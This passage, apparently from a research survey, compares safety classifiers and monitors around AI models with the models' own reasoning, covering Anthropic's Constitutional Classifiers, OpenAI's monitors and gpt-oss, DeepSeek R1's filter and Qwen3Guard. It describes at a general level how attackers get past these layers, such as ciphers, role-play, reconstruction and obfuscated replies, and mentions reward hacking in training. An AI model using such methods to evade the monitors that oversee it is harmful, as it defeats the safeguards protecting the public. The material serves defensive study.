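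Two companies therefore provide the clearest record, but it doesn't establish whether Google, xAI, Meta and Mistral run the same layers around their hosted models, different ones, or none.

| Developer | Model | Date | Separate layer | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1 | December 2024 | Moderation classifiers and monitoring | Unsafe use in general |
| OpenAI | o3, o4-mini | April 2025 | Reasoning monitor | Biology, chemistry |
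| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Blocking classifiers under ASL-3 | Biology |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | Classifiers and reasoning monitors | Biology, chemistry |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 Thinking | March 2026 | Safeguards extended to High cyber capability | Biology, chemistry, cybersecurity |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Luna | July 2026 | Topical classifier and safety reasoner | Biology, chemistry, cybersecurity |
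| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra | July 2026 | As for Luna, with activation classifiers | Biology, chemistry, cybersecurity |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | As for GPT-5.6 Sol, with more context for high-risk accounts | Biology, chemistry, cybersecurity |

### Why developers say they use layers

OpenAI gave its most general reason for combining safeguards when it introduced GPT-5.6, writing that "No single safeguard is sufficient against determined or adaptive misuse". Suppose 10% of a set of attacks produce a dangerous reply from a model, and a classifier misses 20% of dangerous replies. Only 2% of the attacks get through if the two failures are independent, but the full 10% do if the classifier misses exactly the replies that these attacks produce.

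OpenAI trains the model and its classifiers separately to reduce such overlap, but it hasn't published how well this works. The recall figures for GPT-5.6 are a reason for caution, because checking both prompts and replies within one monitoring system gave much less protection than two independent checks would have. A trained model and a separate classifier may overlap less, but only testing both on the same attacks could show that.

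Another reason is that OpenAI, like Anthropic, expects someone trying to make a biological weapon to need repeated help. It also expects serious cyberattacks to take dozens or hundreds of turns. Each extra check is another point at which the attacker could fail, lose the account or draw a human reviewer's attention.

Classifiers also let a developer set different limits for different users. A security researcher may need a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) to prove that a flaw matters, but OpenAI doesn't want to give one to a stranger. OpenAI states that its monitors restrict some dual-use help that it doesn't train the model to refuse. Examples include help with scaling up restricted processes in biology and, in cybersecurity, help with large-scale searches for vulnerabilities by users without trusted access.

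Under the standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of a set of tasks that involved writing proof-of-concept exploits. It completed 92% with Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access programme for vetted defenders doing security work. Even with this access, it fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of arbitrary cyber requests, so the programme leaves some safeguards in place.

When a monitor blocks help for this reason, it applies a narrower rule than Astra's own because OpenAI doesn't know who is asking. It is not correcting a mistake by the model, which may have reasoned correctly that its own rules allow the answer. Such blocks would make sense even for a model that no one could jailbreak. They reflect access policy, so counting them as evidence that deliberation fails would exaggerate the case against reasoning.

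Developers can also adjust access by training the model itself. OpenAI trained Astra to follow a stricter boundary when an account looks risky, and reports a score of 0.977 for safe replies under that boundary in biology. As models get better at applying different rules to different users, adjusting access may become a weaker reason to keep a separate classifier.

### Whether the classifiers guard only against disasters

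One could object that this applies only to a narrow group of harms. OpenAI's specialised monitors cover biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and Anthropic's classifiers began with a similar concern. Perhaps developers trust the model's own deliberation almost everywhere and add classifiers only where a failure could kill many people or shut down a power grid.

The objection is largely right about what the mere presence of classifiers can show. Let $p$ be the chance that a model gives a dangerous user harmful help, $d$ the share of such failures that a classifier stops, $H$ the resulting harm, and $C$ the cost of the classifier, including the annoyance to legitimate users, all measured over the same set of requests. The classifier is worth having when:

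$$p \times d \times H > C$$

If $H$ is enormous, a developer should add the classifier even when $p$ is tiny. The classifier's existence alone therefore doesn't show whether the model fails often or rarely. The growth of OpenAI's monitors from o3 to Astra doesn't show how often the models fail either, because the harm the models could do was growing at the same time.

Direct tests of the models provide better evidence about $p$. After Astra's new training, about one in twelve of OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreaks still worked on it, and a determined attacker would choose prompts more like these than like ordinary ones. For cyber misuse, then, OpenAI was guarding against a weakness it had measured, not just a hypothetical one. This is less clear for o3, which had passed almost all the tests OpenAI reported when the company added its monitor.

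Some safeguards outside the model also cover less catastrophic harms. The moderation classifiers around o1 covered unsafe use more generally. For Astra, OpenAI describes system-level limits on what teenagers can see and a feature called safety context, which combines warning signs of self-harm or violence from several conversations. But these additions do little to answer the objection. The limits for teenagers apply a different rule to a different audience, and safety context supplies information that a single conversation may not contain, so neither implies that Astra reasons badly about the information it has.

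The specialised classifiers therefore provide almost no evidence against relying on deliberation for ordinary harmful requests, such as help with a scam or a threatening letter. A developer might reasonably trust a model's own judgement on these requests and accept an occasional failure. But the claim that reasoning makes preparation unnecessary covers all harmful requests, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has been willing to act on it in biology and cybersecurity, where a mistake would do the most harm.

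## Measured effects and costs of classifiers

A classifier's value depends partly on what share of the model's failures it stops and on its costs. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured both in *Constitutional Classifiers* by attacking a Claude model with and without classifiers. A year later, many of the same researchers described how Anthropic had made the system cheaper and harder to break.

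### From written rules to training examples

The researchers start with a constitution, a list of plain-language rules for what the classifier should block and allow. For chemical weapons, the harmful list includes purifying restricted chemicals, and the harmless list includes high-school chemistry. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post about the paper, gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

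A "helpful-only" model, which Anthropic trained to assist with anything, then writes requests in every category and answers to them. Another model filters out accidental refusals. The harmless examples matter as much as the harmful ones. If a classifier can't distinguish a chemistry lesson from a weapons recipe, it needs a high threshold to avoid blocking students, and the high threshold lets attacks through. Adding harmless examples improved robustness by more than 40% in one test.

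The process so far covers only the rules' subjects, so the researchers then added forms of attack. They translated and paraphrased the examples, changed the system prompts, rewrote the examples in the style of known jailbreaks, and combined these changes. For one version of the system, they also gave a model descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and had it write new attacks. When they varied the number of changes used in training, classifiers trained on more of them were generally more robust. Attack data therefore helped even when the training data already covered the rules' subjects.

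The input classifier is a language model fine-tuned to judge the user's prompt. It is also trained to block attempts to set up a code with the model, whatever the code is for, because an encoded answer might get past the output classifier.

The output classifier judges the reply while the model is still writing it. After each token it estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful, and the system stops the reply if the estimate passes a threshold. The training loss is:

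$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}+\sum_{T'=1}^{T}\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\;p(y=1\mid t_{1:T'})\big)$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the full reply is harmful and 0 otherwise, and $t_{1:T'}$ is the first $T'$ of its $T$ tokens. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}$ penalises a wrong probability, and the sum applies this penalty at every position, so the classifier learns to recognise a harmful reply early. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}$ is the ordinary next-token prediction loss, which helps prevent overfitting, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. In about 1.2% of 10,000 test attacks, harmful information appeared before the classifier stopped the reply.

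### Attack success with and without the classifiers

The researchers built an automated test on chemical weapons from published jailbreaks, techniques from in-house red-teaming and text transformations such as ciphers. They discarded any prompt that failed against a helpful-only model, so every remaining attack could work on a model with no defences. The test also included techniques held out from the classifiers' training data.

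Without classifiers, 86% of these attacks succeeded against the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Adding the classifiers cut the success rate to 4.4%, so they stopped about 95% of the attacks that the model did not block by itself. The researchers chose the classifiers' thresholds using their jailbreak dataset, which may make the result look slightly better than it is. Also, nobody revised the attacks after seeing them fail.

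The researchers also tested four versions of the system on a random tenth of the prompts that people had written in an earlier bounty programme.

| System | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | about 16% |
| Claude with its usual safety training | about 14% |
| Claude with an input classifier | 2% |
| Claude with input and output classifiers | 0.5% |

The starting rate is low because participants often altered the question to get it past the classifiers, and the answer then no longer counted as harmful. Even so, Claude's safety training removed only about two percentage points, while the classifiers removed nearly all the rest.

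Training a model on attacks may still be useful. Sharma and colleagues report that they tried classifiers because, in preliminary experiments, fine-tuning on successful attacks did not reliably generalise, for instance from ordinary text to code. But OpenAI's results with Astra suggest that developers have since found better ways to train the model itself.

### What the bounty hunters found

Before the automated test, Sharma and colleagues had paid people to attack a prototype built around the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions, for rewards of up to $15,000 per report. None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions in even half the detail of an unguarded model. Under a stricter standard of about the same detail as the unguarded model, the most successful participant answered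 six questions across all their reports.

But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. A system that refuses that much will stop many attacks without recognizing them as attacks, so the bounty results are weak evidence about classifiers that a company could deploy.

In February 2025, Anthropic opened a demonstration to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, 339 people made attempts in more than 300,000 chats. Nobody passed all eight questions until the last two days, when four people did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

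Successful methods included ciphers, role-play and replacing dangerous words with innocent ones. Anthropic had foreseen at least the ciphers, since it trains input classifiers to block them, but this had only made them harder to use. The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two respects: an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

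Sharma and colleagues use a simple model to argue that an imperfect classifier can still prevent most of the harm. Suppose a weapon requires 50 steps, and a novice with an unguarded model has a 95% chance of completing each one. With classifiers, the novice gets a full answer 60% of the time and a half-detailed one, which gives a 50% chance of success, the other 40%. The chance of completing a step is then:

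$$0.6\times0.95+0.4\times0.5=0.77$$

The chance of completing all 50 steps falls from $0.95^{50}\approx7.7\%$ to $0.77^{50}\approx0.0002\%$. The researchers present this calculation only as an illustration. It allows only one attempt at each step, but a real novice could notice a failure and ask again, so the true reduction would probably be much smaller.

### What the first system cost

The classifier version in the automated test added 23.7% to the computation needed to run Claude. In a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised refusals by 19 (0.38 percentage points), which was not a statistically significant increase.

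Users who ask about chemistry are refused more often. Claude already refused 3.6% of a sample of chemistry-related user requests, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The classifiers also wrongly blocked 1.5% of the harmless school and college chemistry questions in one benchmark and 26% of the very difficult ones in another. Larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes at the same level of robustness, which suggests that the smaller ones weren't good enough at chemistry.

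### Reading both sides of the conversation

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that further red-teaming found in this design. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker scatters pieces of a forbidden request through harmless-looking material and has the model reassemble them. In an output obfuscation attack, the attacker has the model disguise its reply, for instance with code words that make sense only to someone who has read the prompt.

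These attacks also make the model less competent. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions without an attack, but only 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. Each question has four answer choices, so 32.3% is not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The gap between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that someone could find an attack that reduces the model's ability even less.

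The researchers' solution was an exchange classifier, which judges the prompt and then keeps judging the reply together with the prompt. A reply about "food flavourings" may look innocent until it is read with a prompt that defines the term. The researchers found that their existing input classifier could do this without special training. But it was larger than the old output classifier, so the safeguards needed 50% more computation.

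To reduce the cost, they put a smaller classifier in front. It judges every exchange and passes about a tenth of them to the stronger classifier, which decides whether to block. The small classifier can raise many false alarms without annoying anyone, because an alarm leads only to a second check. If the stronger classifier costs 1 unit per exchange and the smaller one a third of a unit, the average cost is:

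$$\tfrac{1}{3}+0.1\times1\approx0.43$$

The new system used 5.4 times less computation than the exchange classifier alone. Some of the saving came from an updated and better-optimised version of the stronger classifier, which reduced computation threefold by itself, rather than from the use of two stages.

OpenAI also uses two stages, but its fast classifier detects subjects such as biology. Anthropic trains its first stage to detect jailbreak attempts, so that stage depends more on anticipating how people will attack.

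### Reading the model's activations

The researchers then replaced the small classifier with a probe. As Claude processes each token, it produces thousands of internal numbers called activations, and the probe takes a weighted sum of them to produce a score $z_t$ for how harmful the exchange looks at token $t$. Claude has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe for a typical open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

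Training the probe is harder than it sounds, because each training example has only one label for the whole exchange. A harmful reply may begin with several harmless sentences, and an ordinary loss would punish the probe for scoring them as harmless. The researchers therefore average the score over the last $M$ tokens, which gives $\bar z_t$, and weight each position by how suspicious the probe already finds it:

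$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_t w_t\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\sigma(\bar z_t)\big),\qquad w_t=\frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'}\exp(\bar z_{t'}/\tau)}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns a score into a probability, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. The researchers used $M=16$ and $\tau=1$. If the averaged score is −3 in the harmless opening and 3 in a later dangerous passage, a position in the dangerous passage counts about 400 times as much as one in the opening. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting puts most of the penalty on the worst false alarm. This suits the system because one alarm can stop a reply. Averaging keeps a single odd token from triggering an alarm.

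In a test on about 7,000 exchanges written by red-teamers whose work had never been used to train the classifiers, the probe let through about 1.4% of attacks. This nearly matched a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining the two worked better than using either alone or combining two separate classifiers. Their mistakes overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers, perhaps because the probe used different information.

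### The final system

In the final design, the probe monitors every exchange and sends about 5.5% to the Haiku 4.5 classifier. The system then combines the two scores to decide whether to block. Red-teamers attacked all four designs, and the researchers counted high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half as much detail as an unguarded model.

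| Design | Relative computation | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is large. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the final system would require roughly 1% extra computation if applied to Claude Opus 4's traffic.

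The gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are small. If the final design had been as easy to break as the oldest one, red-teamers would have found an average of about 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time. The questions and rewards also changed between programmes. The three newer designs all had lower rates than the oldest, so some improvement is likely, but the table isn't enough to rank them.

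By January 2026, about 1,736 hours of red-teaming had produced no universal jailbreak of the final design. This is limited evidence of robustness, because bounty participants had also failed to find a jailbreak that made the two-stage design answer every question in full detail, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks of that design with substantial effort and automated tools.

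The refusal rates are easier to picture as blocked requests per million:

| System | Rate | Per million |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 bounty prototype | 44% | 440,000 |
| First system in the automated test | 0.38% | 3,800 |
| Separate classifiers, as measured in 2026 | 0.073% | 730 |
| Final system | 0.05% | 500 |

These figures are upper limits on wrongly blocked requests, since some of the people blocked presumably wanted something dangerous. Anthropic describes the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop, but the 0.38% is an increase estimated from 19 conversations, while the later figures come from far more traffic. The final system refused about a third less than the older design, for which a rate of 0.073% was measured in 2026.

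### What two imperfect layers leave

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model lets through 8.5% of attacks and a classifier catches 90% of them. Out of 10,000 attacks, 850 get past the model and 85 get past both, so the share that succeeds is:

$$0.085\times0.10=0.85\%$$

An attacker would need about 118 attempts per success instead of about 12. But this holds only if the two layers fail independently. Let $p$ be the model's failure rate, $m$ the classifier's failure rate on all attacks, and $\rho$ the correlation between their failures. Then:

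$$P(\text{both fail})=pm+\rho\sqrt{p(1-p)\,m(1-m)}$$

If 8.5% of attacks fool the model ($p=0.085$), the classifier misses 10% of attacks ($m=0.10$), and the two kinds of failure have a moderate correlation of 0.3, about 3.4% of attacks succeed. That is four times as many as if the failures were independent, and an attacker needs about 30 attempts on average. The classifier catches 90% of all attacks, but only about 60% of those that fool the model.

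The model and the classifier probably miss some of the same attacks. Both are often language models from the same company, so wording that disguises the subject of a request may get past both. Attackers also discard whatever either layer stops and build on what gets through, which leads them toward shared weaknesses. It therefore matters that the probe and the separate classifier made different mistakes.

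Testing the model and classifiers together accounts for any overlap in their failures, so the drop in attack success rate from 86% to 4.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet already includes it. But the same 95% reduction may not hold for a model that refuses more reliably by itself, since the few attacks that still succeed against it may also be the hardest for classifiers to detect.

### Classifiers that reason

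An ordinary classifier has to infer the rules it enforces from labelled examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a reasoning model that instead takes a written policy and a piece of content, works out how the policy applies, and gives a decision. The company released two sizes for anyone to use. If a gaming forum wants to ban posts about cheating, its staff can write a policy and revise it the next day without retraining the model. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* contrasts the model with older safety models such as LlamaGuard, which have fixed definitions of what is unsafe.

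The released models follow the approach of OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner, which reviews replies in systems such as GPT-5. OpenAI trained the Safety Reasoner by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgements. In some launches, safety reasoning has taken as much as 16% of OpenAI's total computation. This figure isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 1%, because OpenAI also uses the Safety Reasoner on images and video, but reasoning about content clearly takes a lot of computation.

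OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on the released models includes a test in which each model judged content under several policies at once and had to get every judgement right.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% |

OpenAI made the safeguard versions from the two gpt-oss reasoning models at the bottom. The original models could already reason, so the gain of 11 to 14 percentage points must come from training on the task. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard reasoning directly from a policy.

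This kind of classifier relies mainly on deliberation, since it considers which rules apply when it receives a request. Its policy writers have to anticipate harmful subjects but not the disguises attackers will use. Developers do anticipate disguises if they add a rule against, say, coded messages, or include jailbreaks in the training examples. OpenAI does not specify whether its training examples include jailbreaks. A Constitutional Classifier also begins with written rules, but Anthropic turns them into training examples and adds known attack styles in advance.

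Sharma and colleagues roughly compared trained classifiers with Claude 3.5 Sonnet prompted to act as a classifier, in one version with instructions to reason step by step. On the same chemical weapons attacks, the trained classifiers stopped more attacks, added fewer refusals and cost less, even though they were built from a smaller model. This favours training a classifier in advance over prompting a model to reason about each case, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet was not a reasoning model, and a modern one might do considerably better.

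Outside research suggests that reasoning helps a classifier when the classifier is trained to reason. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *GuardReasoner*, trained a classifier on 127,000 examples containing 460,000 written reasoning steps. Its average F1 score across 13 benchmarks, which accounts for both missed harms and false alarms, was about 21% higher than LlamaGuard 3's and about 6% higher than that of GPT-4o, which was prompted to reason but had no such training.

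*Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) compared gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, a separate classifier, with a model trained to draft an answer and check it before replying. The classifier resisted jailbreaks better than LlamaGuard but worse on average than the self-checking model. LlamaGuard also judged the results, so its own errors may have affected them. Still, the comparison suggests that developers may be able to get the benefit of checking answers without a second model.

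Reasoning classifiers may also be vulnerable to prompt injection. When OpenAI tested the gpt-oss-safeguard models as chatbots, a use it advises against, they resisted one kind of prompt injection less well than the original gpt-oss models. The smaller safeguard model scored 0.512, compared with 0.639 for the original. The test did not measure classification, but the result is a reason to check whether instructions hidden in the content can change the classifier's decision.

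### Whether the guarded models reasoned

The comparisons with and without Constitutional Classifiers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which answered without a long chain of thought. They therefore show how much classifiers added to a model that relied on training alone to refuse harmful requests, but not how much they would add to a model that reasons at length before answering. Sharma and colleagues discuss the January 2025 work on inference-time compute only briefly, calling it promising but potentially slow and expensive, and present classifiers as a complement to it.

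The later experiments used Claude Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, all of which can reason at length. But Cunningham and colleagues compared classifier systems with one another. They did not compare them with the same models unguarded or vary how long the models reasoned. OpenAI's CyberGym test comes closer to measuring the effect of safeguards on a reasoning model, because it tested GPT-5.6 with safeguards on and off, though under a single jailbreak.

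The comparison also involved two different models, because the oldest design guarded Sonnet 3.7 and the exchange classifier guarded Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues think this made little difference because the system's robustness depends mostly on the classifier. They cite the earlier work on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model. If Opus 4 reasoned better than Sonnet 3.7 about the attacks it received, some of the improvement credited to the exchange classifier is due to the model.

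## Open-weight reasoning models

When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), anyone can download and run the model. The developer can recommend a classifier but can't make anyone use it, so protection depends on the model's training unless whoever runs the model adds filters. Releases of open-weight reasoning models therefore seem to be a natural test of whether deliberation is enough protection without a classifier.

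Publishing a model's weights also creates difficulties that hosting it doesn't. Someone can retrain the model to stop refusing, and can read its whole chain of thought. Wu and colleagues found that exposing the chain of thought can make longer reasoning a weakness.

### Safety training in gpt-oss

OpenAI released two open-weight reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI used deliberative alignment to train them to refuse forbidden requests, resist jailbreaks and follow higher-priority instructions when instructions conflict. It also filtered harmful material out of the pretraining data, especially hazardous knowledge about biology. This filtering may limit the damage even when a jailbreak works, because the model has less hazardous information to give.

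Instruction priority matters because several parties may control one copy of the model. For example, a hosting company might run gpt-oss for a developer who builds a homework app for students. OpenAI ranked system messages highest, followed by developer messages, user messages, and text from tools, such as a web page the model has fetched. It trained the models to follow this order by using examples of conflicting messages, much as it had with o1.

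OpenAI compared the results with o4-mini, a model it offers only as a hosted service. Each score is the share of tests passed.

| Test | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known jailbreaks, non-violent crime | 0.979 | 0.960 | 0.980 |
| Known jailbreaks, violence | 0.983 | 0.979 | 0.991 |
| Keeping the system message secret | 0.832 | 0.881 | 0.993 |
| Resisting a user's injection against the system message | 0.780 | 0.639 | 0.917 |
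| Protecting a phrase named by the developer | 0.909 | 0.661 | 0.912 |

The open models resisted known jailbreaks about as well as o4-mini but were generally worse at protecting higher-priority instructions. OpenAI says it doesn't know why. All three models reason, so the gap is another sign that resistance to jailbreaks doesn't guarantee resistance to prompt injection.

The jailbreak scores come from published attacks that nobody adapted to these models. On a harder set of conversations resembling real use, gpt-oss-120b avoided unsafe output in only 69.2% of cases about non-violent crime, though o4-mini did worse, at 65.8%.

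In the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI warns that some developers will need "extra safeguards" to match the protections around its hosted models. It says they can fine-tune gpt-oss to resist jailbreaks they encounter, and that they should not show users the chain of thought without filtering or summarising it. Such fine-tuning amounts to adversarial training by the deployer, so OpenAI evidently did not regard the models' reasoning as a substitute for it.

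### Assuming that someone will remove the refusals

In the "Adversarial Training" part of the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI describes acting as an attacker with plenty of computing power, not training a model to resist attacks. It trained gpt-oss-120b to comply with harmful requests, then gave one version more training in biology and web browsing, and another more training on cybersecurity challenges.

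OpenAI concluded that neither version reached its High threshold for dangerous capability. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model scored at or near gpt-oss-120b's level. These results were an argument for release that didn't depend on the model's refusals, because OpenAI assumed in its testing that an attacker had already removed them.

OpenAI released gpt-oss without a mandatory classifier, but it had put a biology monitor around o4-mini, which resisted known jailbreaks about as well as gpt-oss. The clearest difference was that OpenAI ran o4-mini on its own servers, where it could enforce a monitor. The lack of a mandatory classifier is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI trusted deliberation to keep gpt-oss safe.

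### How DeepSeek trained R1 for safety

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, with open weights in January 2025. DeepSeek runs R1 as a service with an external filter and has published results with and without that filter, which allows a more direct comparison.

DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a safety dataset of 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. The company used the dataset to train a reward model, which scored R1's responses during reinforcement learning. The reward model assessed the chain of thought as well as the answer, whereas OpenAI had hidden the chain of thought from its judge model in deliberative alignment.

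Safety was a small part of R1's training. The final stage of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used general instructions and preference-based rewards only in the last 400. It had found that using these rewards for longer could lead to reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without improving.

The reinforcement learning data also included 12,000 questions about harmlessness, according to the supplement to the *Nature* version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). The descriptions of these questions and of the 106,000 prompts don't specify whether any were jailbreaks. R1 is therefore an example of a reasoning model with some safety training, but it can't be cited as one trained without attack data.

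### The filter around DeepSeek's service

DeepSeek's risk-control system checks conversations with R1 for unsafe replies, such as an explanation of how to forge a prescription. After each exchange, it compares the user's message with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the message and reply to DeepSeek-V3, a model without reasoning training, along with eleven written safety standards. V3 must analyse the reply before giving a verdict, and the system can then withdraw the reply. The user might already have read some of it by then.

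The written standards begin with a warning to V3 about jailbreaks, including role-play and leading questions. DeepSeek thus anticipates some general forms of attack, but through V3's instructions rather than by training a classifier on examples. The keyword list is weaker because an encoded request may contain none of its words.

To test the system, DeepSeek wrote 1,120 questions in Chinese and English about discrimination, crime, harmful behaviour and ethics. It then combined them at random with jailbreaks from a collection of 2,232. A version of GPT-4o classified each response as safe, unsafe or a rejection. The figures below are percentages.

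| System | Unsafe, plain questions | Unsafe, jailbreaks | Rejected, plain questions | Rejected, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 17.6 | 36.4 | 8.1 | 8.9 |
| V3 with risk control | 5.3 | 2.3 | 25.4 | 46.5 |
| R1 | 25.2 | 85.9 | 5.6 | 1.9 |
| R1 with risk control | 8.5 | 4.3 | 27.3 | 87.3 |

DeepSeek's risk control system, a filter outside the model, cut R1's unsafe responses to jailbreaks by about 95%. This shows that such a filter can still stop most unsafe responses from a model that reasons at length before answering. Sharma and colleagues had measured almost the same drop for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the tests were different, so the match is a coincidence.

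Risk control was less effective on plain questions, where it cut unsafe responses by only about two-thirds. Let $k$ be the share of unsafe exchanges that the keyword list flags, and $v$ the share of those that V3 then catches. The share that the whole system stops is roughly:

$$k\times v = 1-\frac{\text{unsafe rate with risk control}}{\text{unsafe rate without it}}$$

For jailbreaks this comes to about 0.95, so the keyword list must have flagged at least 95% of the unsafe exchanges. Jailbreaks add a lot of text to a question, which may make a keyword match more likely, and V3's instructions include checking for manipulation. But DeepSeek doesn't describe testing against attackers who could study the filter and choose words that avoid it, and such attackers would probably succeed more often.

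The filter also withdrew some acceptable answers. On plain questions, it reduced the share of responses that were neither unsafe nor rejections from 69.2% to 64.2%. All of these questions concerned sensitive subjects, so the result can't be used to estimate how often the filter would interrupt ordinary conversations.

### R1's weakness without the filter

DeepSeek built V3 and R1 from the same base model, but jailbreaks produced unsafe responses from R1 more than twice as often as from V3. R1's ability to reason did not make it robust to them. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an independent study, also found some evidence that R1 was substantially less safe than V3. The study notes that R1 had not had extensive safety training and reports that R1 could write jailbreaks that worked on itself and on models from Google and Meta.

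V3 and R1 were trained differently after the base model, so this comparison can't show that reasoning caused the weakness. R1's visible reasoning may also have raised its unsafe rate. On HarmBench, a public safety benchmark, R1 without risk control scored 58 out of 100 when DeepSeek hid the reasoning and 35 when it included it. DeepSeek doesn't specify whether the judge saw the reasoning in the jailbreak test. If the judge did, some of the responses counted in the 85.9% may contain harmful reasoning followed by an acceptable answer, though a user could read that reasoning too.

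OpenAI's o1 did much better on the same jailbreaks, with 12.1% unsafe responses and 79.8% rejections. DeepSeek attributes the rejections to o1's heavy reliance on an external risk-control system. But DeepSeek tested o1 only as a complete service, so it couldn't tell whether the model or a filter had refused. Deliberative alignment might explain much of the difference.

DeepSeek's results are strong evidence against expecting any reasoning model to resist jailbreaks by itself. They are weaker evidence about a model that has learned its rules well. DeepSeek also didn't test whether R1 resists more attacks when it reasons longer.

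DeepSeek filters R1 on its own service and recommends that developers who offer the model as a service add a similar risk-control system. It therefore can't have released the weights without an enforceable filter because it believed R1's reasoning made filtering unnecessary. Jailbreaks seem to have remained a problem for a later DeepSeek model, since FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* found that a public jailbreak for DeepSeek-V3.2 worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

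### A companion classifier from Qwen

Some developers publish a separate classifier that anyone running an open model can add. Alibaba's Qwen team, which makes the open-weight Qwen models, released Qwen3Guard in three sizes, the smallest with 0.6 billion parameters. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes two versions. One judges a complete prompt or reply, while the other checks the prompt and then each token of the reply as the model writes it.

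The Qwen3Guard team trained its classifier on more than 1.19 million examples. To generate prompts, the team divided its safety policy into detailed subjects and had language models write requests on each. It paired harmful requests with harmless ones of similar wording so that the classifier wouldn't learn to flag requests just for containing an innocent verb. Most of this prepares the classifier for harmful subjects rather than disguised requests. The team did anticipate attacks as a category, since Qwen3Guard also has a jailbreak label, which it applies only to prompts.

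The classifier can label content "controversial" as well as safe or unsafe. A children's education service could block controversial content, while a forum for adults might allow it. Because the people who run an open model don't all want the same rules, a classifier is useful even if the model always meets the standards it was trained to meet.

The team also trained Qwen3Guard on the chains of thought of open reasoning models, including R1. These are difficult to classify as they are generated because they are long, informal and loosely organised. For about 86% of responses that contained only an answer, the token-by-token version first flagged unsafe content in the same sentence that human reviewers had marked. When responses included reasoning, it detected the unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of cases. A reasoning model therefore gives an outside filter more text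 to check, and the filter may take longer to detect a problem.

### Training a Qwen model on jailbreaks

The Qwen team also used the classifier to train Qwen3-4B, a small model that can answer with or without reasoning first. The training prompts came from the harmful part of WildJailbreak, a public collection of plain requests and jailbreaks. The team had the model answer each prompt eight times and discarded prompts whose answers were all safe or all unsafe, since they would teach the model little.

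If the reward depended only on safety, the model could earn it by refusing everything. When the team tried a safety-only reward, the model refused 95.2% of the time with reasoning on. The test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones, so if that rate covers the whole set, the model refused at least 49% of the harmless prompts.

A second reward also took account of helpfulness. If $h$ is a helpfulness score from another model, the reward was:

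$$r=\begin{cases}\min(-10,h) & \text{if the reasoning or answer is unsafe}\\ \min(-5,h) & \text{if the model refuses}\\ h & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Refusing usually earns more reward than giving harmful help, but a safe and useful reply earns the most. If a user asks how to forge a prescription, the model might earn the most reward by explaining how to see a doctor cheaply.

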